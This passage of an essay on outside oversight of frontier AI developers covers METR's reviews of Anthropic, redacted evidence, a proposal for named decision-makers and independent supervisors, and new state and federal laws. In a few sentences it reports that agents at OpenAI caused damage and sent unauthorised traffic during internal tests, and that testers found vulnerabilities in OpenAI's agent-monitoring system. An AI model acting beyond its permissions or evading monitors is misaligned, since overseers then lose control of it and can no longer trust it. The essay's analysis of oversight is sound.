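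METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The lowest answer in the survey was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, every answer would have been recorded as "unlikely". The survey also included a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see", wording that may have nudged people toward a reassuring answer.

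Five employees at first gave a higher probability. Anthropic followed up and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It found no sign of strong pressure, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

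METR thought the question was too narrow. Progress could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, even if AI had not automated a researcher's whole job.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of any report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement is therefore some evidence about the risk from Opus 4.6, but no reason to trust a similar survey about a stronger model.

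METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, and wrote a second version of its review to account for the expected correction. The terms of this pilot allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic did not do so and redacted nothing, but METR wants future agreements to let companies redact reviews but not block them.

### An estimate without most of its evidence

Redaction mattered a great deal in the next assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted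 access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, an index of test scores, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

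Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence involved, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

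The explanation is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help others speed up their own. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outside reader cannot tell how much each reason contributed. A second team or a government body could examine the withheld evidence in confidence and say whether it agreed with METR, but nobody has announced such a check.

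The public learned something new even from a redacted assessment. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report that put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

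The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

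METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free computing and decided what it could see. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It criticised them anyway, but a less established evaluator might not have.

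Once outside inspectors leave, they also cannot tell whether the company has fixed the problems they found. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting live systems, but METR has not verified this.

### A name, a supervisor and two clocks

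Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* that evaluators of this kind can look and warn but cannot stop anything. In their view, people give away control of AI one delegation at a time, until nobody in the organisation can refuse. They propose three measures. A company could begin by publishing its own answers, without waiting for a contract or a law.

The proposal first requires a named person for every consequential decision. Before anyone acts on the decision, a record sets out who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone can still stop or undo the decision. The record also notes any warning the named person overrides, and what happened is added later. The public sees a summary, while the full record goes to an outside supervisor, who keeps the challengers' names private so that junior staff can object safely.

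This covers standing instructions too. An agent keeps running after the person who set it up has changed jobs, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would give each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. The lender might authorise its agents to approve loans of up to $5,000 until 31 March. The agents would stop if nobody renewed the authority by then.

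The supervisor would lead an independent team working inside the company, with the same access as an employee and money from a fund that several developers pay into. A short, published list would set out the actions the supervisor could halt, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of ability, or letting agents operate outside a test environment. The chief executive could not dismiss the supervisor.

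Rosenbacke and colleagues take the idea from banking, where it has also failed. Switzerland's financial regulator had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor can have access, expertise and formal authority and still hesitate to act when stopping would do large and immediate damage.

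Finally, each developer would publish its build time and an independent team's checking time for every new system. The ratio of the two times does not measure safety, because a review's length does not show how good it is. The developer would therefore also commit in advance to what reviewers must finish before the next step can begin. The supervisor would measure both times, since a company could start counting build time late or define a review so narrowly that it ended early.

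Suppose the lender switches its agents to a new model every 60 days, and one team takes 90 days to check each model. After 360 days, the team finishes checking the fourth model just as the seventh arrives. Under this rule, the lender would have to wait for each check before switching again. It would never be more than one model ahead of its reviewers, but it could switch only four times a year instead of six.

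In practice, reviews already lag behind AI development. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* would have seemed fine a year earlier. METR's review of the report appeared on 5 November, 113 days after that cutoff. If Anthropic were progressing at twice its earlier pace, it would have made more than seven months of progress at the old pace in that time.

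### Whether the named person is only a scapegoat

If nobody understands how the agents decide, a person who signs for their decisions may be just another moral crumple zone, named in advance to take the blame.

The objection defeats part of the proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, to record every decision involving an advanced system and name someone who could have overruled it. At the lender, employees would again sign off on loans they had no time to review, and the record would only make them easier to blame.

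The proposal works better for the decision to let the agents run. The lender's head of lending cannot explain why an agent refused a particular applicant, but she can know which checks the staff have done, what those checks left unexplained, and whether anyone has compared approval rates. She can also refuse the agents permission without understanding them, because nobody understanding them can be enough reason. If she lets them run, she is accountable for accepting an uncertainty that she knew about and could have refused to accept.

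Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge her on how she decided, not on the outcome. She could use the record to defend a reasonable decision that went badly, but not to defend ignoring a warning without a written reason. They concede that too much personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate down.

But all this assumes she could really have said no. If refusing would cost her a bonus, or the directors would replace her with someone more willing, her name on the record still makes her a scapegoat. Toyota lets any worker stop the production line by pulling a cord, and forbids anyone to punish them for it. An inspector could check for similar protection at the lender by asking when the head of lending last refused or delayed a change to the agents, and what happened to her afterwards. If she has never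 refused anything, the inspector could have the lender run a drill in which she suspends the agents for an hour.

Better rules for the named person won't make anyone safer if every available system is equally opaque and the company will certainly use one of them. A record that she approved a system without understanding it would only give the public someone to question. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that their proposal depends on technical control, and they do not claim to have shown that the proposal works. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

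### What companies have promised and what laws require

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work. Permanent access would fix one weakness of METR's visits, since a permanent team could have seen the unauthorised traffic at OpenAI in May and still been there in July.

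Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the pledge but point out gaps in it. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can issue orders. As of October, no developer had said who outside the company could stop anything. METR's autumn assessment began too early to test the pledge, but it shows what the companies have yet to settle. An evaluator with an employee's access could still face redactions or find that the company had dropped a question halfway through.

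State laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues quote a provision requiring developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The agents at OpenAI did their damage during internal tests, so a law that covered only released products would not have applied to those tests. But an accurate description doesn't ensure that a company manages these risks well.

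New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A short deadline helps only once somebody recognises the incident, and OpenAI took nearly two months to recognise one.

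Illinois goes further and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit should reveal whether a company follows its own framework, but a year is a long time between audits for a company that now makes two years' worth of progress in one.

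Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so it is closest to the supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. None had become law by early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

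| Arrangement | What outsiders see | Who could stop the work under it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessments | What each company agrees to show | The company | Carried out |
| September pledges | What an employee can see | The company | Promised |
| California and New York laws | Published frameworks and reported incidents | The company | In force in California, from January 2027 in New York |
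| Illinois law | The results of a yearly independent audit | The company | Audits from 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act | What government evaluators find inside the company | The government | Discussion draft |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor | What an employee can see, and every decision record | The supervisor | Proposal |

Government evaluators would need expertise to use their power well, and would have to compete with AI developers to hire people who have it. They would also need to hear what the company's own staff had noticed, unlike the responders at OpenAI in June, who had not.

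These laws and bills apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, so they would not cover a lender that only uses one. Financial regulators can already demand a lender's records and restrict its business, but they would need staff who think to ask for approval rates by group before anyone complains.
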